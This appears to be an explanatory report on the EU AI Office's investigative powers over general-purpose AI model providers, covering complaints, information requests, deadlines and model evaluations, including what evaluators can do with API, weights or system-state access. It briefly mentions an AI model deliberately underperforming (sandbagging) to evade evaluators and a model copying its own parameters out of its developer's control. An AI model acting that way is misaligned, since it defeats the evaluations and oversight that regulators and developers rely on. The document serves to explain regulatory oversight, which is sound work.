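# The AI Office's investigative and corrective powers over general-purpose AI model providers

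## The AI Office, the models it supervises and the rules it enforces

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises companies providing general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. Its powers come from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was amended in July 2026. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from these companies, test their models, order changes, take a model off the EU market and impose fines.

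Under the AI Act, national authorities enforce the rules for most AI products, while the Commission alone enforces those for the general-purpose models underlying them. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, calls this a hybrid arrangement and gives OpenAI's GPT‑5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples of such models.

### Models, systems and providers

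An AI system is a product that uses one or more models. A chatbot, for example, is a system, and the trained model that produces its answers is a component of it. The European Commission explains in its Q&A on the Act that a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. AI agents, which carry out actions as well as answering questions, are systems that typically contain a general-purpose model, so both sets of rules apply to them.

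The legal definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page requires a general-purpose AI model to show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into many other products. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

None of this gives companies a numerical threshold, so the Commission set one in its guidelines. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes roughly that much computation. A model above the threshold may still be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may be general enough. The guidelines are not binding, as the European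 Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, which matters more to a company making near-term decisions.

The duties attached to models fall only on the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. The company can be headquartered anywhere. "Placing on the market" means the first commercial supply in the EU, which the Commission reads broadly to include access through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or a model built into an app. Purely internal use can also count if the company needs the model to deliver a product or service to others in the EU, or if the use affects the rights of people there.

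A downstream provider builds an AI system on a model, its own or somebody else's. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model is responsible for the tool, but not for the model unless it modifies the model so heavily that it becomes the provider of the modified version. The Commission's indicative cutoff is a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the firm would have to use more than 10^25 on its modification. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. Few modifications currently come close to this cutoff, and a firm that does exceed it has to document only its own changes and new training data.

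It is not yet settled whether the rules apply to a company that sells its model only outside the EU if a customer builds the model into a product sold in the EU. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a widely read guide to the Act, thinks they could well apply, but adds that this has yet to be confirmed in practice.

### When a model carries systemic risk

The Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models, which it classifies as models with "systemic risk". This means a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The impact may come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

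A model can enter this group through its capabilities or by designation, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. It qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. That is a hundred times the figure for an ordinary general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The criteria include test results, the number of users, scalability and access to tools, according to answers published by the European Commission.

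A provider must itself notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the presumption's threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Since providers must book computing capacity for large training runs well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before a run begins. The total includes operations used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible, but excludes those used to train the model that generated the data.

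A provider can then argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. Evidence of good safeguards will generally not be enough, because the Commission considers that a model still presents a risk even when safeguards reduce it to an acceptable level. The full duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If it agrees, they stop applying from then on.

The 10^25 threshold is fixed, while the standard for "most advanced" changes as models improve, so as training runs grow, more models will cross the threshold without being near the frontier. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technical change makes this necessary, subject to a veto by the European Parliament or the Council. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the figure was still 10^25.

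### The duties

Article 53, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, places four main obligations on every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation on the model, covering training, testing and evaluation results, and provide it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rightsholders' reservations of their rights. And it must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it trained the model on, using a template from the AI Office. The article also imposes a general duty to cooperate with the Commission.

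Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before its model goes on the EU market.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from some duties, unless the model has systemic risk. If anyone may use, modify and redistribute a model without paying, and its parameters, architecture and usage information are public, the provider is exempt from both documentation duties and need not appoint a representative. The provider must still have a copyright policy and a training summary, because nobody can tell from a model's parameters what went into the training data.

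For models with systemic risk, Article 55 comes on top. Its text, on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, requires the provider to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
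- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The Commission understands a "serious incident" to include events such as a death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious damage to property. The term also covers serious security breaches, including the theft of a model's parameters and a model copying its own parameters out of the company's control.

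Words like "adequate" and "state of the art" are vague enough that two competent engineers could disagree about whether the same security set-up complies. Much therefore depends on who has to prove what, which the code of practice helps determine.

### What signing the code of practice changes

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and independent experts drafted it in consultation with industry and others. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern all providers, while the chapter on safety and security concerns only those whose models carry systemic risk. Most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed the code, according to the European Commission's answer *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, published ahead of August 2026.

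A signatory can use the code to show that it meets its duties. A company that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies, and the Commission assesses those means. The Commission has also promised to focus its enforcement against signatories on whether they follow the code, and to trust them more.

Signing the code mainly changes where an inquiry starts and how much a company has to explain. The AI Office keeps all its powers over signatories. The Future of Life Institute points out that following the code creates no legal presumption that a provider complies. The Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, the official European technical standards that may one day replace the code. The Commission also offered signatories a grace period, in which the AI Office would treat incomplete implementation as good faith rather than as a broken promise, but only for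 the first year, up to 2 August 2026.

### One authority under two names

*Article 88*, as reprinted by the law firm activeMind.legal, gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V", the chapter that contains the duties on general-purpose models. It also obliges the Commission to entrust this work to the AI Office.

Article 3 defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission and provides that every reference to the AI Office means the Commission. The AI Office therefore has no separate legal existence. When it demands a document, the demand legally comes from the Commission, and a company that wants to challenge a formal decision must sue the Commission in the EU courts.

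The official reason for centralising enforcement is to make the best use of expertise at EU level, according to the European Commission's *Recital 162* page. A more practical reason is that 27 national authorities would have had a hard time testing frontier models. Member States had to name their authorities and contact points by 2 August 2025, but Marcelin found that in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27.

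Others can prompt the AI Office to act. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, may ask the Commission to use its powers when their own work requires it. Downstream providers may lodge complaints, and they are well placed to do so because they have the model's documentation and work with the model every day. The scientific panel can send a qualified alert. The Act lets private individuals complain only to a national authority, and it is unclear whether such a complaint can concern a model rather than a system.

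### The timetable

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission had no formal means of enforcing them. Instead, it held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, working-level talks with providers about how they assess and reduce risks. Its enforcement powers, including the power to impose fines, took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission said beforehand that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because the dialogues remain its first choice. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 came into force on 10 August 2026 and sets detailed rules for model evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine.

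Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This exception can also cover later releases, because the Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the long first phase of training) as one model. A model released in late 2026 with a new name and new abilities may therefore come from the same run as one that was on the market in mid-2025, in which case its provider does not yet have to comply for that release. Outsiders often cannot tell, because the answer can depend on unpublished details of the training. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, writing in WSGR Data Advisor, advise providers to work out which of their models are covered and to keep a record of their reasoning.

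The Digital Omnibus on AI (the Omnibus), *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), amended the Act when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, a week before the AI Office's powers over models took effect. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, and gave the AI Office separate powers over many AI systems whose maker also provides the underlying model. The powers over models stayed the same. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists no amendments to Articles 88 to 94, which govern supervision and the provider's procedural rights, or to Article 101 on fines. The Omnibus also requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources for its enforcement work. This may matter in practice, although the clause leaves the EU's budget procedure unchanged and so guarantees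 no particular sum.

### The powers in order

A full case would follow the steps below, though the AI Office does not have to take every step. A provider that refuses to hand over documents or grant access risks a fine for the refusal alone.

1. Structured dialogue: an optional exchange between the AI Office and the provider before a formal step.
2. Request for information (Article 91): a formal demand for the documentation the provider must keep, or for other necessary information.
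3. Evaluation (Article 92): the AI Office, or independent experts on its behalf, examine the model because the documents do not settle whether the provider complies, or in order to investigate a systemic risk.
4. Measures (Article 93): the Commission requests steps to comply, measures against a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.
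5. Fine (Article 101): up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The legal texts can establish what the AI Office may do at each step and what rights the provider has. Only the Office's practice since August 2026 can show how it uses its discretion. Older European regimes give an idea of how such powers work over time, and experiments can measure what an evaluator misses when it has too little access.

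## Demanding documents and information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents just to check whether a provider complies, without suspecting a violation. Because the Office supervises dozens of companies, it has to choose which to examine first, and the Act gives several outsiders a way to influence that choice.

### What can set off an inquiry

The Office can act on what it finds through its own monitoring. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89* page, it may take "the necessary actions" to check that providers follow the Act and that signatories keep to the code of practice. The Act does not list these actions, but they would surely include reading the training summaries that providers publish and asking about a serious incident that a provider has reported. Recital 162, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes investigations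 that the Office opens on its own initiative after such monitoring. The recital is reprinted on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*.

Downstream providers exercise their right to complain through a form of their own. A company that builds on its own model would hardly report itself, and the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page describes the channel as one for firms whose system contains a model "from another provider". The form appeared on 31 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) page. A complaint must contain:

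- the model provider's point of contact;
- the facts, the provisions at issue and the reasons why the complainant thinks the provider broke them;
- any other information that the complainant considers relevant;
- an explanation of why the complainant counts as a downstream provider.

The last item comes from the Commission's instructions, and the others come from Article 89. The complainant signs the form, which can be in any official EU language, and emails it, preferably with supporting evidence. The point of contact should be easy to find for the larger models. Google, for example, has a page called *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact*, where the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers can send questions about its model documentation.

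Article 89 gives a right to complain about any alleged infringement of the Act, but the Commission's complaint form covers only Articles 53 to 55. The form therefore excludes the duty in Article 52 to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk. A firm that suspects its supplier of not disclosing a very large training run would have to rely on Article 89 directly and hope that the Office accepts a complaint made outside the form.

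Complaining can also be risky for downstream firms, because the channel is not anonymous and many of them depend on the company they would be reporting. *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, from the trade publication PPC Land, cites the channel's privacy statement and reports that the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the file. The accused provider can also obtain access to the file to defend itself, but the procedural regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), rules this out until the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. PPC Land still expects the exposure to affect how often firms use the channel, which seems right. People who work with a model provider can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

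The complainant gets a reference number, and a notice if the complaint is ineligible or outside the Office's remit. Article 89 does not oblige the Office to investigate and sets no deadline for a reply. If a complaint leads the Commission to open proceedings that may end in a fine, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them without one. The complainant has no such right if the Commission never opens those proceedings.

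The European Commission's *Article 90* page sets out two grounds for a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The panel must have reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. The first ground has no size threshold, so an alert could concern a fairly small model that turns out to be dangerous. The second is useful when a provider has failed to notify the Commission of a model, or when the Commission might designate the model itself. The alert must include the provider's point of contact, the facts and the panel's reasons, and it can include material the panel has gathered on its own initiative.

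An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, a reprint of the panel's regulation. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), so at least 31 must support an alert. According to the regulation's preamble, also reprinted by Springlex (2025), a majority is required because of the possible consequences for the provider, and the AI Office should supply a secure interface for sending alerts and evidence. After receiving an alert, the Commission may, but need not, use its powers once it has informed the AI Board.

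National market surveillance authorities may ask the Commission to act on a model under Article 88(2) where this is necessary and proportionate, but the article sets no deadline for an answer. But when they ask the AI Office to look into an AI system that the Office itself supervises, the Office must say within four months whether it will act, according to the final text of the Omnibus published by the Council of the EU.

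Article 75(3) applies when a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it cannot get information about the underlying model. If the authority has made all appropriate efforts, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The Office then enforces access and passes on what it considers relevant within 30 days. The Omnibus left the provision unchanged, but the main duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 at the earliest, so national authorities will probably rarely need to use it before then.

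### What the AI Office may ask for

The AI Office decides whether to hold a structured dialogue before making a request, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, which carries the text in force since 27 July 2026. A provider cannot insist on a dialogue, and the article does not set an agenda or timetable for one.

It is not clear how the structured dialogue relates to the technical compliance dialogues that the Office has held with providers since 2025. The two may look much alike to participants, but the label matters because, under the procedural regulation, an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can fine the conduct in question. A request for information also restarts it. A provider would therefore do well to ask which kind of dialogue it is in.

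A provider should also be careful about what it tells the Office in a dialogue. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists, among the grounds for a fine, having failed to comply with an Article 91 request "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The second part can be read as covering either replies to formal requests only or anything a provider tells the Office, including in a dialogue.

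The AI Office can request two kinds of material. The first is the documentation that the provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, such as the technical documentation and the records of safety testing. The second is "any additional information" that is necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The necessity test applies only to this second kind. This makes sense because the law already requires the provider to have the documentation, so handing it over takes little effort. The provider may have to research or compile additional information, such as how it calculated its training compute or when it gave a customer a particular document.

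For open-source models, the Office will often be able to request only additional information, because a provider exempt from the documentation duties does not have to keep a file that the Office could demand. The Office therefore has to show why it needs each answer.

Article 91 allows the Office to demand documents and information from the provider, but not from the cloud company that hosted the training run or the contractor that supplied the data. It also does not give the Office a right to enter premises or interview staff. It applies only to providers of general-purpose AI models, so a company that denies being one can dispute the request on that ground.

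If the scientific panel needs information from a provider, it must submit a substantiated request to the Commission, which may then ask the provider for the information. The information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks, but the panel can seek it for purposes other than assessing compliance. For example, it might want data on a model's abilities in order to decide whether an alert is justified.

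Every request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and indicate the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The stated purpose is the provider's main protection. If the Office says it is checking the provider's copyright policy, for example, the provider can reasonably question a request for a data centre's floor plan. EU courts have developed similar limits on information requests in competition cases.

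The provider or its representative must reply. For a company, this means the people who can represent it by law or under its statutes, so an engineer who knows the answer cannot simply submit it on the company's behalf. Authorised lawyers may reply for their clients, but the client remains "fully responsible" if the information is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. A fine requires intent or negligence, but a company that let its lawyers submit a figure it had never checked would have trouble showing that it took care.

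### Whether a provider has to answer

EU competition law distinguishes a simple request for information, which a company may decline to answer, from a decision, which it must obey. The Omnibus introduced the same distinction for the AI Office's powers over AI systems. Article 91, which covers models, mentions only a request, and lawyers can read it in two ways.

On one reading, every Article 91 request is compulsory. Under the article, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101(1)(b) allows the Commission to fine a provider that fails to comply. The general duty to cooperate in Article 53 also supports this reading. The word "request" is weak evidence against it, since the Act also uses that word for measures as drastic as taking a model off the market. Recital 164, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, treats such requests as a way of enforcing the rules.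 Christoph, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow, also reads the power as compulsory in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Writing in May, Christoph distinguished the period when the Office could only engage informally from the period after its powers took effect on 2 August, when it "can compel".

On the other reading, a company does not have to answer a first request, and the obligation comes only with a later, more formal act. The article requires a request to mention the fines for wrong or incomplete answers but not the fine for giving no answer, which is odd if silence is an offence from the start. It also does not require the Commission to tell the company about its right to go to court, whereas the Omnibus requires this for compulsory requests about AI systems. The procedural regulation has the Commission adopt a decision when it wants access to a model for testing,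 but there is no equivalent provision for information requests.

The Office's own wording has helped this second reading. Its first requests, sent on 24 August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, still calls them formal requests and warns that they were not as simple as the title may suggest. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published two days later, combined the two positions. It reported that companies are legally bound to answer, but that if one does not, the Commission can send a second request and, after that, fine the company for failing to reply.

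The stronger reading is that Article 91 requests are compulsory. Article 101 provides a fine for failing to comply with an Article 91 request, and Article 91 contains no other instrument. If these requests were voluntary, the Commission could never use that part of the fining clause. A defender of the voluntary reading could reply that the Commission can issue its second request as a decision, and that the clause is meant for those cases. That is possible, but neither article mentions such a decision.

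The disagreement is therefore about the first letter. A company that does not answer it would have a decent defence if the letter also said that there is no obligation to reply, as a simple request about an AI system must say. Without such a statement, the title alone seems a weak reason to ignore a provision that contains the word "shall". Only the EU courts can settle this.

The Commission cannot immediately fine a provider for ignoring a request. It must first send preliminary findings and give the provider an opportunity to be heard, so the risk of a fine may matter less to most providers than it seems. But if the Office cannot assess compliance from documents, it may evaluate the model itself, which is far more intrusive than a questionnaire. Christoph points out that the Commission's guidelines announce more requests, and more detailed ones, for providers that have not signed the code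 of practice. Christoph also puts the maximum fine for an unanswered request at 1% of turnover, but Article 101 has no such lower tier, so the general ceiling applies.

The procedural regulation allows the Commission to use its investigative powers before opening proceedings, so a request does not mean that it has opened a case. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the first round of requests, to more than 30 companies, as a preliminary step.

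### Deadlines, signatures and delivery

Neither Article 91 nor the procedural regulation sets a minimum period for answering a request. The Commission sets the deadline and must take account of the relevant facts, the interests concerned and the need to move the investigation along. A provider that needs more time must ask before the deadline expires and give reasons. The Commission may refuse after considering whether the reasons are good enough and whether the delay could harm the investigation.

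Periods start on the working day after the event that triggers them, so a provider that receives a request on a Friday starts counting on Monday. After that, weekends count, but a period that would end on a weekend or public holiday runs to the end of the next working day. This comes from a 1971 regulation on time limits, which applies to EU law generally.

Providers must send their replies electronically, with at least one qualified electronic signature. This is the most secure type of electronic signature under EU law and has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. The signer needs a certificate from an approved issuer, so a company outside the EU that has never used this type of signature should get a certificate before the first request arrives, or have its European representative sign.

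A document counts as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgment. Taken literally, this means a provider that replies on the evening of the deadline could be late if the Commission sends its acknowledgment the next morning. Sending everything a few days early is a sensible precaution.

Some documents do not count as received at all. This happens if:

- the document, or part of it, does not open or is unusable;
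- it contains viruses, malware or other threats;
- the Commission cannot verify the signature.

The malware rule could cause trouble for providers of the most advanced models. Providers test whether their models can write code for cyberattacks, and the full test records may contain working attack code. The Commission's scanners might reject those records if a provider attaches them without warning.

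The Commission must tell the sender about the problem without undue delay, hear its views and give it a reasonable time to correct it. If digital transmission is impossible or exceedingly difficult, the provider may use registered mail or, if that fails too, deliver the documents by hand. When information flows in real time, for instance through a programming interface, the Commission decides how and for how long the provider must share it, and may first ask the provider to suggest another method.

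### One request from complaint to reply

Suppose a small software firm in Tallinn sells a contract-checking tool built on a Californian company's model. The model went on the EU market in spring 2026 and came from a new training run, so the transitional period for older models does not apply. The firm has asked three times for documentation on the model's known limitations and has received only a link to a marketing page.

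On 11 January 2027, the firm emails a signed complaint to the AI Office. The firm names the model provider's contact point, attaches the correspondence and argues that the provider has breached its Article 53 duty to inform companies that build on its model. The Office replies with a reference number.

On 18 January, the Office invites the provider to a structured dialogue, which takes place on 27 January. The provider says the documentation exists and is available to all customers, but cannot say when it sent the documentation to anyone. The Office could continue the dialogue, but decides to send a request for information, which the provider receives on Friday 5 February.

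The request cites Article 91(1) as its legal basis and states that its purpose is to assess compliance with the duty to inform downstream providers. It covers every version of the documentation since the model's release, which the provider must already have, and a list of the dates on which the provider gave each version to customers. The list is additional information, which the Office needs because the dispute is about whether anyone received the documents. The request sets a deadline of 21 days and mentions the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

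The 21 days start on Monday 8 February and would end on Sunday 28 February, so the provider has until the end of Monday 1 March. On 23 February, its lawyers ask for an extension to 12 March, explaining that the delivery dates are spread over two sales databases. The Commission accepts the reason but thinks less time is enough, and extends the deadline to Wednesday 10 March.

The lawyers submit the reply on Monday 8 March with a qualified electronic signature. The next day, the Commission tells them that the file with the delivery dates does not open. The file therefore does not count as received, and the Commission gives them until Friday 12 March to replace it. They send a working copy on 11 March, and the Commission acknowledges it the same day, two months after the complaint.

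The list shows that the provider gave the documentation only to its forty largest customers. If the lawyers had left out the smaller customers to make the list look complete, the provider would have been responsible for that too.

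## Testing the model: access and independent experts

Documents can settle a complaint like the Estonian firm's, which was about who had received what. They are much less useful for finding out what a model can do, because they show only what the provider tested and chose to write down. Article 92 of the AI Act therefore allows the AI Office to examine the model itself, and the Commission to bring in independent experts to do so. The Commission has set out how this works in Articles 2 to 4 of the procedural regulation.

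### Two grounds for an evaluation

The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds for evaluating a model. The Office may check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is "insufficient". It may also investigate systemic risks at EU level without asking for documents first, but only for models with systemic risk.

The compliance ground covers every general-purpose model. The Act does not define "insufficient". The condition is easy to meet if the provider has not answered at all, or if it claims in its file that the model refuses to write malware but includes no test results. It is harder to meet if the provider has answered every question and the Office does not believe the answers. Well-founded doubts should probably be enough, since a provider could otherwise avoid testing by writing confident replies, but the provider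 could contest this in court.

The systemic-risk ground applies "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, so an alert is a typical trigger but not a requirement. The panel can also send an alert about a small but dangerous model, but the Office could investigate that model on this ground only if the Commission first designated it as a model with systemic risk. If the model did not meet the criteria for designation, the Office would have to rely on the compliance ground and would have fewer obligations to check, because Article 55 would not apply.

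CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of computer, communications and internet companies, asked the Commission to clarify that access to a model is a last resort. The Commission did not do so. Article 92 supports this reading for compliance checks, but when investigating systemic risks, the Office may seek access without trying other means first.

### Before the Office requests access

The AI Office must consult the AI Board, the body of Member State representatives, before it evaluates a model. National governments can object to a planned evaluation, but the Office does not need the Board's consent. Article 92 does not set a deadline for the Board's opinion.

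The Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests access. Under Article 92, this dialogue covers the provider's internal testing of the model, its safeguards against systemic risks, and its other procedures for reducing those risks, whereas Article 91 does not specify what its dialogue should cover. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted the dialogue to be compulsory. It argued that the provider's existing processes and documents might answer the Office's concerns and make more intrusive access unnecessary.

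The Commission left the dialogue optional, as it is in the Act, and an implementing regulation would have been an odd place to make it mandatory. The Office will often want a dialogue anyway, because it has to specify the access it needs, which is difficult without knowing which versions of the model and which internal tools exist.

A request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose and the reasons for it. It must also set a deadline for the provider to grant access and mention the fines for failing to do so. This makes it harder to argue that a first letter is not binding than it is under Article 91. The procedural regulation also provides for a formal decision, which the provider can challenge in the EU courts, although a challenge does not by itself suspend the decision.

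### What kinds of access the Commission can demand

The decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including the time limit. It may also set minimum technical requirements for performance, latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how many requests it can handle). An evaluator may need to run the same task thousands of times to find a rare failure, and if a provider granted access but allowed only ten requests a minute, the test might take months.

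The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Article 2 lists several kinds without defining them. In their ordinary technical sense, they allow an evaluator to do the following:

| Kind of access | What an evaluator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | Send the model large numbers of prompts from the evaluator's own software and study the answers. The evaluator generally sees what a customer sees, including the effect of any filters. |
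| Internal access | Use the model through the company's own tools, which may offer versions and settings that customers never get. |
| Source code | Read the programs that train, run and filter the model, and check whether a safeguard described in the documents really exists. |
| Model weights | Study the numbers that make up the trained model, trace what happens inside it as it answers, or train it further to see what it can do once it stops refusing. |
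| Hosting infrastructure | Examine the computers that run the model, including who can log in, what protects the weights from theft and which version customers get. |
| System state | Look at the instructions, memory and intermediate results the model is using during a session, change them, and see how its behaviour changes. |
| Employee-level access | Do what the provider's staff can do, which may include reading internal test results and usage logs. |

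The Commission could ask for more than employee-level access, because under the regulation access "may include but is not limited to" it. For example, it could ask for both the ability to copy the weights and access to customer logs, even though in a well-run company very few people can copy the weights, and those who can may have no access to the logs.

The right kind of access depends on the question. Suppose a provider claims that its model will not help anyone make a nerve agent. An evaluator with API access can measure how often the model refuses. To find out whether the model could give dangerous help if somebody got past the refusals, the evaluator would want a version without safeguards, or the weights. Prompting the model cannot show whether a thief could steal the weights, so for that question the evaluator has to inspect the infrastructure. Experiments can measure how much evaluators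 miss when they have only an API.

The provider must also ensure that the access is free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Technical constraints could include a low cap on requests, or a filter that automatically suspends any account used to ask about weapons. "Other" constraints would presumably cover contract terms, such as a ban on trying to bypass safeguards or a confidentiality clause that stops evaluators from reporting their findings. Because of the word "materially", a provider need not remove every inconvenience.

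Neither the Act nor the regulation sets how long access lasts. The deadline in the decision is for granting access, and the Commission would have to set the duration as one of the conditions. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026), who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, asked for longer access periods for models with systemic risk and a right to extend them. He pointed out that evaluators widely regard time as closely tied to thoroughness. The Commission did not include a rule on duration.

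### What companies and others said about access

The Commission published its draft of the procedural regulation on 12 March 2026 and accepted comments until 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). It adopted the final version on 20 July. The industry groups wanted a shorter list of kinds of access, but the final version kept every kind listed in the draft.

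Many objections to the draft were about proportionality. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, called employee-level access "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard" and suggested "access necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives" instead (PPC Land, 2026). The criticism is fair, since employees' access depends on how each company sets its internal permissions. BSA also complained that the draft did not tie the extent of access to the purpose of the evaluation.

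Such concerns also came from outside the companies that might face an evaluation. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) supported close scrutiny of models because insurers and pension providers rely on them and remain responsible for the results. But it noted that the draft set no explicit upper limit on access, and suggested limiting access to what was necessary and proportionate.

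The final text requires access to be "appropriate", which is weaker than "necessary and proportionate". The difference may not matter much in court, because proportionality is a general principle of EU law that binds the Commission anyway. CCIA Europe had complained that the draft's list on employee-level access seemed open-ended, but the Commission's final wording makes clear that it is.

#### Source code and weights

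BSA asked the Commission to delete source code from the list, arguing that proprietary information could reach competitors. The deletion would have achieved little, since Article 92 itself mentions source code. BSA had a stronger case on model weights, because the Act does not mention them and the Commission had to rely on the phrase "further appropriate technical means and tools".

BSA argued that model weights are trade secrets and a prime target for hostile states and organised crime. Anyone who has them, it said, can retrain the model for another purpose. It also feared that governments with weaker rule of law would make the same demand. It added that the code of practice does not require signatories to give outside evaluators the weights, and instead accepts API access, testing on the company's premises or secure hardware.

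By contrast, Uuk argued that some systemic risks cannot be found through an API. Uuk's example was a 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models. METR had warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have deliberately performed badly without METR noticing. Uuk concluded that detecting this would have required access to the model's internal reasoning. This is a good argument for giving evaluators more than ordinary API access, but a weaker one for demanding the weights, since a provider can often show evaluators a model's written reasoning without sharing them.

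The two sides are closer than they seem, because evaluators could access the weights without the provider sending a copy to Brussels. The Commission sets the conditions of access in each decision, and it could have the evaluators work on the provider's own machines. BSA itself suggested secure environments in which the developer keeps custody of the weights. But the regulation does not oblige the Commission to choose this option, so a provider worried about theft would benefit from proposing a workable version during the structured dialogue.

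Uuk also wanted the regulation to confirm that evaluators can test a model with and without its safeguards. The final text does not mention versions without safeguards. The Commission can probably still demand access to them, because the list of kinds of access is open-ended and the Commission treats all versions from the same large pre-training run as one model.

#### Live systems and other companies' servers

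The draft would have let the Commission "inspect and modify system state interaction with the model", a phrase that is hard to parse. BSA worried that evaluators could alter a model while customers were using it, and wanted to limit the power to inspection. The Commission kept "modify" but changed the wording to refer to the system state "during interaction with the model". This seems to describe changes within a test session more than changes to the live product, though it does not quite rule out the latter.

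Many models also run on cloud platforms that belong to other companies, and BSA pointed out that the provider may have no legal authority to give the Commission access to them. Thousands of copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, may be running across the EU, with none on the provider's own servers. BSA proposed limiting the duty to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, with a separate procedure for approaching hosting companies.

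The Commission adopted neither proposal. Article 92 imposes duties only on the provider and its representative, so the Commission cannot use it to force a cloud company to cooperate. A provider that cannot grant access despite trying should have a defence, because a fine requires intent or negligence. That defence would be weaker if the provider had signed a new hosting contract after the regulation came into force and never asked for a clause on regulatory access.

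#### Switching off the logs

The Commission may require the provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Providers commonly log how people use their models. A provider that could read the evaluators' prompts would know which dangers they were investigating, and could adjust the model before they finished. It could also collect the test questions, making them useless for testing later models.

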